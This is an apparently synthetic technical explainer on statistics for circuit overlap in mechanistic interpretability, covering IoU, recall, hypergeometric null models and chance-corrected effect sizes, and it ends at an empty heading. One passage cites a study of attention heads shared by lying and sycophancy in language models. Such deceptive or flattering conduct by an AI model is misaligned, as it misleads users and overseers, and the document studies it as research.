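# Null models and overlap statistics for circuit components shared across tasks

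## How circuits for two tasks are found and compared

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this research looks for circuits. A circuit is the set of parts that a search procedure selects as responsible for the network's behaviour on one task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Researchers can count the parts that circuits for two tasks share, and they often take a high count as a sign that the network handles both tasks by a common mechanism. Whether that inference is justified depends on how many parts the circuits would share even without a common mechanism, which depends on how the researchers identified the circuits.

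Mechanisms can be described in ways other than as circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions work from the 1990s that modelled recurrent networks as finite-state automata. Interest in circuits has nevertheless kept growing.

### The network as a graph

Most of the overlap studies concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each position starts with the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token. Layer by layer, each part of the network reads from this running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A final matrix then turns the total at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

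Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each earlier position and copies a transformed, weighted mix of their contents to the current one. An MLP block processes each position separately, passing its vector through a wide layer of neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small and familiar, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

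Since all of these parts write to the same stream, any of them can influence any later one. The nodes of the resulting computation graph are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the final logits, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts the edges of GPT-2 small in closed form. A head reads the stream at three separate inputs (query, key and value), and in layer b, counting from zero, each of these can receive from 1 + 13b earlier nodes. This gives 31,320 edges over all heads and layers. The MLP blocks receive another 1,014 and the logits 157, for a total of 32,491.

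A component is any unit of the network that a researcher can count as in or out of a circuit: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or an edge. The number of components depends heavily on which unit is used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Tasks, ablation and faithfulness

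A task in this literature consists of clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a metric. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give the example of subject–verb agreement. The clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by a plural verb, the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" by a singular one, and the metric is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Another much-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt introduces Mary and John and says that John gave something to someone, and the model should complete it with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

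The corrupted prompt partly defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that swapping a random name into the corrupted IOI sentence changes the task to preferring the right name to a random one, rather than simply producing the right name. Two studies of "IOI" can therefore target slightly different circuits.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by overwriting its output and measuring the change in the metric. They may replace the output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on the corrupted prompt. Activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so a drop in the metric after zero ablation may come from giving later layers an input unlike anything in training, rather than from removing something the task requires. Using the value from the corrupted prompt, called activation patching,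 largely avoids this problem because the network produces each patched value on a real input.

Researchers test a whole circuit the same way. They run the model on clean prompts, send corrupted values along every edge outside the circuit, and record the metric. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m_C$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $m$ is the metric for the full model on clean prompts, and $m_\emptyset$ is the metric when everything in the model carries corrupted values. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model. Values above 1 occur when the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

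Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured an average logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on clean IOI prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit has to reach about 3.23 to meet their target of 85% faithfulness. On their task of naming the country that a capital belongs to, the averages are 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, because the corrupted prompt contains the capital of a different country. A circuit that gave the two countries equal logits would count as 52% faithful on that task. The same percentage can therefore reflect quite different levels of competence, which matters when a study compares circuits that were all cut at one level of faithfulness.

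### Scoring the components

Patching edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each edge, 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small and far more in larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from node u to node v the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt s. In words, it multiplies how far the output of u moves under corruption by how steeply the loss responds at v. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the score of every edge.

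A straight-line estimate fails where the slope is flat at the clean prompt although the loss changes further along. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the contribution of the 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over m points on the line between the corrupted and the clean input:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

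with $z$ and $z'$ now the embeddings of the two whole prompts. Five points proved enough. The gain can be large: on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP produced entirely unfaithful circuits until the researchers allowed it 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoided the failure by giving a high score to one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block. Both methods still estimate the size of an effect poorly. They do better at putting edges in order, and the order is what a researcher uses to choose a circuit.

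### From scores to an overlap figure

The most common measure of overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard index, which is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Computing it from importance scores requires several decisions, each of which can change the result.

Measured overlap depends heavily on whether nodes or edges are counted. In the 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues, every pair of tasks had a node IoU of at least about 0.25, but the typical edge IoU for the same circuits was between 0.05 and 0.15. Edge overlap can be lower because two circuits can include the same head but connect it to different nodes.

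A less obvious problem arises when the two circuits include different kinds of component. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared a circuit for Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year) with one for Colored Objects (naming the colour of a listed object), both in GPT-2 medium. Four of the 18 Greater-Than components (22%) were also in the Colored Objects circuit, which they cite as very low overlap. But nine of the 18 are MLP blocks, and they traced the Colored Objects circuit through attention heads only, so no MLP block could have counted as shared. Among attention heads, the overlap is four of nine, or 44%.

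The measured overlap between two circuits depends on the discovery method. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and a related method, relevance patching, on six tasks in five models. They defined a task's circuit as the heads and MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method thus altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so an overlap figure means little unless the same method produced both circuits. Even then, any bias in the method affects both circuits and can raise their overlap.

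Choices within a method also affect the circuit it finds. Mahale varied seven such choices for IOI in GPT-2 small and attributes 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size to the combination of ablation type and corrupted prompts. This result comes from one preprint on one model and one task, but circuit size directly affects overlap. Replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can also yield a substantially different circuit, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026).

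Each component has a continuous score, so researchers must choose a discovery threshold to decide which components belong to the circuit. The threshold may keep the n highest-scoring components, everything above a fixed score, or the smallest set that reaches a chosen faithfulness. Fixing faithfulness lets circuit size vary. At 85% faithfulness, the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues found circuits containing 0.71% of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for Colored Objects, averaged over five models. Researchers also have to decide whether to rank by absolute score, which keeps components that work against the right answer, or by signed score, which drops them.

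Intersection over union (IoU) and recall both measure the overlap between two circuits. IoU treats the circuits symmetrically, whereas recall divides the number of shared components by the size of one circuit, so a large circuit tends to have high recall of a small one whatever the tasks are.

The last choice is the null model, a stated way of generating random circuits, which is used to calculate how much overlap to expect without any task-specific sharing. The uniform null treats every set of components of the given size as equally likely. A stratified null randomises only within groups, such as layers. The choice of null is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the measured overlap, only how that overlap compares with chance. Hanna and colleagues (2025) find nearly all their overlaps significantly above chance under the uniform null, and they state that significance depends on how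 one models a random circuit.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of heads common to lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), is unusual in specifying every step from the choice of component to the test of overlap. It scores each attention head by how much the head's output to the residual stream differs between two contrasting conditions. For each task, it keeps the √N highest-scoring heads, where N is the total number of heads. It then measures the fraction of these heads that both tasks share and tests that overlap against two null models, a uniform one and one that shuffles heads within layers.

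### Why sharing counts as evidence

Interest in overlap comes partly from a weakness in circuit analysis. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits in this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could be read as several different sequences of logic gates. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so a circuit that passes its faithfulness test may be one of many that would have passed.

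Evidence from outside the task would help to choose among them, and reuse looks like such evidence. If an account of IOI were an artefact of the IOI prompts, there would be no particular reason to expect its components in the circuit for another task. Merullo and colleagues argue that reuse also matters in practice, because if the model handled every task in its own idiosyncratic way, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. They found a 78% overlap between the heads for IOI and those for Colored Objects, and an intervention designed from the IOI analysis raised accuracy on Colored Objects from 49.6% to 93.7%. The intervention is much stronger evidence than the overlap because it tested a prediction about what the shared heads do.

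Overlap alone is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that it is more likely with such a mechanism than without one, and circuits can share components for other reasons. Two large circuits in a small graph will share some by chance. Some components may also be necessary for almost any task, and Li and Subramani object that earlier work on reuse, including that of Merullo and colleagues, does not distinguish this case from a shared algorithm. A component in both circuits may also do different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that one head can serve several tasks, often producing distinct outputs for each.

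Low overlap is also unreliable evidence against a common mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) finds that searches on different relation tasks return different sets of heads, but that these sets repeatedly contain a part that transfers between tasks. It attributes the differences to distributed and redundant computation. When Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their analysis in GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten for Colored Objects did not overlap, yet several of the IOI heads behaved the same way on both tasks.

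## Measures of overlap between two circuits

Three counts describe the overlap between two circuits: the size of each circuit and the number of components they share. For example, a discovery method might select 40 of a model's 400 attention heads as circuit A and 20 as circuit B, with 10 heads in both. Then 30 heads are only in A, 10 are only in B, and the two circuits together cover 50. Each common measure of overlap divides the 10 shared heads by a different quantity.

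### Definitions

Write a for the size of A, b for the size of B, and s for the shared count. IoU divides by the size of the union, which is a + b − s because adding the two sizes counts the shared heads twice:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{s}{a+b-s} = \frac{10}{50} = 0.20$$

The Dice coefficient divides by the average size of the two circuits:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2s}{a+b} = \frac{20}{60} = 0.33$$

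The overlap coefficient, which some papers call intersection over minimum, divides by the size of the smaller circuit:

$$\text{overlap coefficient} = \frac{s}{\min(a,b)} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.50$$

Directional recall divides the overlap s by the size of one circuit, chosen as the reference. It is s/a = 0.25 when A is the reference and s/b = 0.50 when B is.

The term "recall" comes from tests of automatic discovery methods, in which researchers compare a method's circuit with a reference circuit that somebody worked out by hand. Recall is the share of the hand-made circuit that the method found, and precision is the share of the method's circuit that belongs to the hand-made one. Hanna and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which edge attribution patching scored high on both. When two circuits come from different tasks, neither is a natural reference, so a researcher has to choose one or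 report the overlap as a share of each circuit.

| Measure | Formula | Symmetric? | Value in the example | Highest value possible for sizes 40 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared count | s | yes | 10 | 20 |
| IoU | s / (a + b − s) | yes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dice coefficient | 2s / (a + b) | yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Overlap coefficient | s / min(a, b) | yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall with A as reference | s / a | no | 0.25 | 0.50 |
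| Recall with B as reference | s / b | no | 0.50 | 1 |

### Sameness and containment

IoU and Dice are useful for checking whether two circuits are the same, since both equal 1 only when the circuits are identical. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is larger than IoU whenever the overlap is partial, but the two measures always rank pairs of circuits in the same order. Neither shows whether the circuits differ in size. Two 30-head circuits with 10 heads in common have an IoU of 0.20 and a Dice coefficient of 0.33, and so do a 10-head circuit and a 50-head circuit that contains it.

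The overlap coefficient and recall are suited to testing whether one circuit contains the other. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two recalls. It reaches 1 when either circuit lies wholly inside the other, but only the separate recalls show which one is inside.

In their 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues used both symmetric and directional measures to compare circuits for formal tasks, which concern grammar and the forms and meanings of words, with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They used IoU for the main comparison because they wanted to know whether the circuits overlapped, regardless of direction. But the functional tasks were all presented to the model as text, so the functional circuits might have contained the formal ones, and they used recall to test this. Most other circuits covered the small circuits for subject–verb agreement and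 gendered pronouns well. The circuit for hypernymy (completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower"), a formal task, covered much of many functional circuits, while those circuits covered less of it. Hanna and colleagues concluded that functional circuits do not in general contain formal ones, and noted that the pattern seemed to depend mainly on circuit size.

A symmetric measure gives one number per pair of tasks, which simplifies further analysis. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the IoU for every pair of tasks, using the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task (between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The resulting table is symmetric, so the study can compare two models by correlating the upper halves of their tables. With recall, the two halves of a table would differ whenever the circuits differed in size.

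All these measures treat a component as either in or out of a circuit, unlike weighted and rank-based measures, which use the importance scores.

### Ceilings set by unequal sizes

Two circuits cannot share more components than the smaller one has. If B is the smaller circuit, the largest possible shared count is b, and substituting it for s gives the ceiling on IoU:

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{b}{a+b-b} = \frac{b}{a} = \frac{20}{40} = 0.50$$

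If circuit A has a = 40 heads and circuit B has b = 20, their intersection over union (IoU) is at most 0.50, even when A contains every head in B. Their Dice coefficient is at most 2b/(a + b), or about 0.67. Recall with A as the reference is also at most 0.50, because B's 20 heads can cover only half of A's 40.

Circuits for real tasks can differ in size by more than this. In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, the Colored Objects circuit was on average more than four times as large as the one for subject–verb agreement. Even if the larger circuit contained the whole agreement circuit, their IoU would be only about 0.24. These sizes are averages over five models, so the maximum IoU in any one model may differ. The median IoU between tasks in that study was 0.11, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but nearly half of 0.24. Differences in IoU between pairs of tasks therefore partly reflect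 differences in the ratio of their circuit sizes.

The overlap coefficient has the opposite weakness, because it does not fall when the larger circuit takes in more unrelated components. If A grew from 40 heads to 200 without gaining more of B's heads, the overlap coefficient would stay at 0.50, while the IoU would drop from 0.20 to about 0.05. If the discovery method had instead returned 200 heads for A, including all 20 of B's, the overlap coefficient would be 1 and the IoU 0.10. A circuit of all 400 heads would have an overlap coefficient of 1 with every other circuit, whatever the tasks.

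Containment can also result from how a researcher constructs the circuits. Li and Subramani build each task circuit from components that recur across prompts. They measure consistency by a form of recall, the share of each prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. In the strictest version, a component enters the task circuit only if it appears in every prompt's circuit. The task circuit then lies inside every prompt's circuit by definition, and the overlap coefficient is exactly 1. They report an average share of 38.5% across models and tasks for circuits found with EAP-IG. Under the strict rule, this share equals the IoU and measures the size of the task circuit relative to one prompt's circuit.

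Every measure can reach 1 when both circuits are the same size. If each has K components and they share s of them, Dice, the overlap coefficient and both recalls all equal s/K, while IoU equals s/(2K − s). *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* selects the same number of heads for sycophancy and for lying, and reports s/K as the "shared fraction" along with the counts. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks share 13 of 15 heads, a fraction of 87% and an IoU of 0.76. In Microsoft's Phi-4, they share 16 of 40, a fraction of 40% and an IoU of 0.25. The median fraction over the study's twelve models is 67%, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.5.

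### Percentages without a denominator

A paper could correctly report the circuits in the 400-head example as 20%, 25%, 33% or 50% shared, depending on the measure it used. Unless readers know which measure a percentage refers to, they cannot calculate the number of shared heads, even if they know the sizes of both circuits. With circuits of 40 and 20 heads, "50% overlap" means 10 shared heads if it is the overlap coefficient, 15 if it is Dice, and 20 if it is IoU, in which case B lies completely inside A.

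Verbal descriptions can mislead in the same way. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how language models grade text, measures similarity by IoU, separately for edges and components. It then says the circuits of any two of its tasks in one model share "about half or more of their components". A reader could take this to mean that half of each circuit also belongs to the other. If the circuits are of equal size, that overlap gives an IoU of only 0.33, and an IoU of 0.5 means that each circuit shares two thirds of its components.

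Denominators can also change within a paper. Merullo and colleagues report 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, based on 25 shared heads out of 32. They say four heads matter only for IOI and three only for Colored Objects. This implies circuits of 29 and 28 heads with a union of 32, so the 78% appears to be an IoU. The overlap coefficient for the same circuits would be 89%.

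The published 22% for Greater-Than and Colored Objects is a share of the Greater-Than circuit alone, which makes it a recall, while the 78% for the similar pair of tasks is an IoU. If the Colored Objects circuit has 28 heads, its IoU with the nine attention heads of the Greater-Than circuit, four of which are shared, is 4/33, or 12%. The contrast between the similar and dissimilar pairs is therefore sharper when both are measured by IoU than in the published figures. However, recall over the same nine heads is 44%, which makes the contrast weaker.

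Merullo and colleagues' fourth task, naming the capital of a country, has a circuit of seven attention heads and nine MLP blocks. Four of the heads also belong to the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. They report this overlap as both four of seven heads (57%) and four of 16 components (25%), so readers can see why the percentages differ. They say they have no way to quantify overlap exactly, partly because the criteria for including a component in a circuit are not well defined.

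Publishing a, b and s for each pair of circuits would remove the ambiguity, since all the measures follow from them. The two recalls would also be enough, because

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{a}{s} + \frac{b}{s} - 1$$

and the two fractions on the right are the recalls turned upside down. In the example this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, hence an IoU of 0.20. An IoU alone does not determine the recalls unless the ratio of the two sizes is also known. The conversion is exact only for a single pair of circuits. Many papers print averages over several models, and converting an average IoU gives an approximation to the average of the other measure.

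### Origins in research on weight masks

IoU and the overlap coefficient entered this field through research on modularity, the question of whether a network uses separate parts for separate functions. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the individual weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task. They chose weights over neurons because two functions can share a neuron but use different weights.

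One method freezes the trained network and learns a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of being kept. Mask training rewards good performance on the chosen subtask and penalises keeping weights, so that ideally only the weights needed for that subtask remain. Repeating this for another subtask gives a second set of weights to compare with the first.

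Csordás and colleagues compared such sets by IoU and by intersection over minimum, which they call a measure of "subsetness". They included the second measure because it equals 1 when one task needs a strict subset of the other's weights, while IoU is below 1. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) later reported both measures for circuits that edit strings. Hanna and colleagues (2025) cite the work on masks as a precedent for IoU and recall.

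Unequal circuit sizes complicated the results of Csordás and colleagues in 2020. One of their networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not exceed about 0.26. They therefore attribute part of the low IoU to the difference in size and only the rest to specialisation.

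In another experiment, a network added one pair of numbers and then another, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The two additions shared few weights. After the researchers deleted all the weights selected for the first pair, a recurrent network still added the second pair with 100% accuracy and a feed-forward network with 94%, so each network had apparently learned addition separately for each pair. Across these experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation.

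Csordás and colleagues did not know how much sharing to expect, so where possible they avoided drawing conclusions from the amount of sharing alone. They preferred to delete weights and measure the loss of accuracy. An expected amount of sharing has to come from a null model. Under the uniform null, it depends on the total number of components (400 in the example), which does not appear in any of the formulas above.

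## Overlap expected between circuits chosen uniformly at random

Under the uniform null, circuit A in the 400-head example keeps its 40 heads, and circuit B is 20 heads drawn at random from the 400. The distribution of their overlap depends on how many heads A has, not which ones, so A can be the circuit the researcher actually found and only B has to be random.

### The distribution of the shared count

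Each head in B has a 40/400 = 0.1 chance of belonging to A. Over 20 heads, this adds up to an expected shared count of 2. In general, if S is the number of heads shared by chance,

$$E[S] = \frac{ab}{N}$$

where N is the total number of components. The probability of any particular count comes from counting sets. There are $\binom{N}{b}$ ways to choose B. To share exactly s heads with A, B must take s of A's a heads and its other b − s heads from the N − a outside A, so

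$$P(S=s) = \frac{\binom{a}{s}\binom{N-a}{b-s}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(S) = b\,\frac{a}{N}\left(1-\frac{a}{N}\right)\frac{N-b}{N-1}$$

The last factor accounts for drawing B's heads without replacement, which makes the count slightly less variable than it would be with 20 independent draws. In the example, the variance is 1.71 and the standard deviation is 1.31. Random circuits of these sizes share four heads or fewer 96% of the time. The observed overlap of 10 is 8 more than expected, or 6.1 standard deviations.

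The usual test computes the probability that chance would produce an overlap at least as large as the one observed. This upper-tail p-value is the sum of P(S = i) for every i from s up to the size of the smaller circuit. For 10 shared heads, it is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. Hanna and colleagues apply this test to the nodes and edges of circuits in GPT-2 small (2024) and to edges in larger models (2025).

Statistical software usually supplies F(x), the cumulative probability of a count no larger than x. *Combining Density and Overlap (CoDO)* (2016), a paper on overlapping subgraphs, gives the p-value for an observed count s as 1 − F(s − 1). Using 1 − F(s) instead leaves out the observed count and makes the p-value in the example 13 times too small. A normal approximation is worse. It gives the probability of exceeding the mean by 6.1 standard deviations as 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, several thousand times less than the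 exact figure, because the hypergeometric distribution has a longer upper tail when the expected count is small.

Significance doesn't require much overlap. Six shared heads would already give p = 0.009 in the example, although the IoU would be only 0.11.

### Expected IoU

It is tempting to get the chance level of IoU by putting the expected count into the IoU formula:

$$\frac{ab/N}{a+b-ab/N} = \frac{2}{58} = 0.0345$$

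This estimate is slightly too low. Each additional shared head raises the numerator of IoU and lowers its denominator, so each one increases IoU by more than the last. Counts above the mean therefore raise the average IoU by more than counts below it reduce it. Averaging IoU over the hypergeometric distribution gives 0.0350.

The difference is negligible here, but it grows as circuits shrink. For two circuits of one component each, IoU is 1 if the components are the same and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1/N. The shortcut gives 1/(2N − 1), about half of that. For circuits of a dozen components or fewer, computing the average exactly or by simulation is safer.

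With circuits of equal size the shortcut becomes very simple. Mahale uses it in the form k/(2|E| − k) for two circuits of k edges in a graph of |E| edges. If each circuit contains a fraction p of the components, this is p/(2 − p), whatever the size of the network:

| Share of all components in each circuit | Approximate IoU by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 25% | 0.143 |
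| 50% | 0.333 |

The same IoU can therefore be far above chance for edges and no better than chance for nodes. In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, edge circuits contained at most a few per cent of each model's edges, while node circuits contained around 25% of the nodes on average. Two random circuits that each contain 25% of the nodes have an expected IoU of about 0.14, compared with about 0.015 for two that each contain 3% of the edges.

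Mahale's comparison shows how easily the ratio of observed to chance IoU can mislead. The chance IoU in GPT-2 small is 0.0031 at 200 edges, the median size of the circuits in that study. Circuits found under different settings for one task had a mean IoU of 0.14, about 45 times as high, yet Mahale writes that beating chance at this scale "is not evidence of much". The ratio also depends on the circuit size and the average used. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and two random 10,000-edge circuits would have an IoU of about 0.18, higher than the observed mean. The median observed IoU was 0.04, which is 13 times the chance level at 200 edges.

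### Effect sizes that correct for chance

A p-value measures how surprising a count is under the null, not how much the circuits share. If every number in the example were ten times larger, circuits of 400 and 200 heads would share 100 of a model's 4,000 heads. The IoU would still be 0.20 and the overlap would still be five times the expected count, but it would lie 19 standard deviations above chance instead of 6. With tens of thousands of edges, almost any overlap above the expected count is significant. This is why Hanna and colleagues (2025) could find nearly all their overlaps significant even though the median IoU was 0.11.

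An effect size should stay the same when the network merely gets bigger. The simplest is the observed count divided by the expected one:

$$\frac{s}{ab/N} = \frac{sN}{ab} = \frac{10}{2} = 5$$

The circuits can share at most b heads, where b is the size of the smaller circuit, so this ratio can't exceed N/a, the total number of heads divided by the size of the larger circuit. In the example, the limit is 10. It is 2 for two circuits that each contain half the heads and 100 for two that each contain 1%, so a ratio of 2 means the circuits are identical in the first case but overlap only weakly in the second.

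An index from feature selection, the choice of which input variables a statistical model should use, has a fixed upper limit. Selection procedures often return different variables when they run on different splits of the data. To measure how stable a procedure is, Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index based on the size of the intersection with a correction for chance. For two sets of equal size k it divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

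$$\frac{s - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

The natural extension to unequal sizes puts ab/N in place of k²/N and the smaller size in place of k:

$$\frac{s - ab/N}{\min(a,b) - ab/N} = \frac{10-2}{20-2} = 0.44$$

The index is 0 when the overlap is at chance level, 1 when the larger circuit contains the smaller, and negative when the overlap is below chance. Unlike the overlap coefficient, it falls when unrelated components are added to the larger circuit. If A grew to 200 heads and still shared 10 with B, the expected overlap would rise from 2 to 10 and the index would fall to 0.

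The phi coefficient treats membership as a pair of yes-or-no labels on every component, one for each circuit, and takes the ordinary correlation between them:

$$\phi = \frac{sN - ab}{\sqrt{ab(N-a)(N-b)}} = \frac{3200}{10461} = 0.31$$

For circuits of equal size, phi and Kuncheva's index are identical. When sizes differ, phi is lower, because it reaches 1 only if the two circuits are the same. Multiplying phi by √(N − 1) gives exactly the number of standard deviations between the observed count and chance in the test above. In the example, this is 0.306 × √399 = 6.1. A phi of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from chance in a model with 400 heads, but 3.6 standard deviations above chance among the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

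Researchers can also correct IoU itself. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, do this in a study of vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They wanted to know why such models answer questions about images less accurately than matching questions about text. For five tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or in a list of words, they found one circuit for the text version and one for the image version in each of three models. Because larger circuits may have a higher IoU for no other reason than their size, they also built a pair of random circuits with the same sizes for each model and task, and rescaled the result:

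$$\frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

Their components were attention heads and MLP neurons at particular token positions, and they compared the circuits separately for three parts of the prompt. The rescaled IoU was close to zero at the positions of the image or its textual counterpart. It averaged 12% at the question positions and 38% at the last position, where the model generates its answer.

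The correction is probably small in this study. The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and the image circuits 15%, which gives a chance IoU of about 0.05. If that held at every position, the 12% would correspond to an uncorrected IoU of 0.16 and the 38% to 0.41. The formula's upper reference point, an IoU of 1, affects the scale more, because circuits of unequal size can't reach it. A 7% circuit entirely inside a 15% circuit would have a corrected IoU of 0.44. The limit is probably looser at the last position, since Nikankin and colleagues attribute the larger image circuits to the number of tokens in an image. The difference between 12% and 38% may partly reflect how well the circuit sizes match at each position.

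For the circuits of 40 and 20 heads, the four effect sizes compare as follows:

| Effect size | Value at chance | Value in the example | Highest value possible for sizes 40 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed count over expected | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Kuncheva's index, extended | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Phi coefficient | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Rescaled IoU | 0 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

### Indirect object identification and Colored Objects

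Merullo and colleagues report the best-known overlap figure in this literature, 78% between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits in GPT-2 medium, but they give no chance baseline. The model has 384 heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. The published counts imply circuits of 29 and 28 heads with 25 in common.

Merullo and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then for the heads that most affected those, and so on. At each stage they kept the top 2% of heads. Because the cut applies to each stage separately, a circuit can contain nearly 30 heads, even though 2% of 384 is only about eight. They set the threshold after analysing both circuits, choosing 2% because it was the strictest cut that still included every component they had identified for either task.

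Under the uniform null, circuits of these sizes would share 2.1 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 1.35, and have an IoU of about 0.04. The observed overlap of 25 heads is 17 standard deviations above that mean, so uniform chance clearly doesn't explain it. The ratio of observed to expected overlap is 11.8 (the maximum possible is 13.2), the extended Kuncheva index is 0.88, and phi is 0.87. If 32 is the size of each circuit rather than of the union, the overlap is still about 15 standard deviations above chance.

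Merullo and colleagues defend the 78% in another way. They argue that such an overlap is not trivial because circuits for other tasks look different, and they point to Greater-Than and to naming a country's capital. Their published head counts allow the same calculation for these tasks:

| Pair of tasks | Attention heads in each circuit | Shared | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
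| IOI and Colored Objects | 29 and 28 | 25 | 2.1 | 6 × 10⁻³² |
| Greater-Than and Colored Objects | 9 and 28 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Greater-Than and IOI | 9 and 29 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| World capitals and Colored Objects | 7 and 28 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.0007 |

Even the pairs chosen to show low overlap share several times more heads than the uniform null predicts. Merullo and colleagues explain the overlap with Greater-Than by noting that three of the shared heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Such heads are useful on any prompt with repeated text. The uniform null doesn't account for generally useful heads, so rejecting it doesn't resolve the objection of Li and Subramani, who also found heavy overlap between the circuits of unrelated tasks. The contrast between 25 shared heads and three or four is better evidence for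 a specific link between IOI and Colored Objects than the p-value of 6 × 10⁻³², but it is based on very few comparison tasks.

Merullo and colleagues also compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task in two bigger models. In GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, the tasks shared five of the ten. The average overlap under random selection would be 0.14 heads, so the ratio of observed to expected overlap is 36, three times the ratio in GPT-2 medium. The Kuncheva index, however, is 0.49, compared with 0.88 in GPT-2 medium. The ratio is higher because its maximum is 72 for ten heads out of 720, compared with 13.2 for the GPT-2 medium circuits. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the tasks shared none of the ten, which would happen 92% of the time under random selection.

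### Masks over individual parameters

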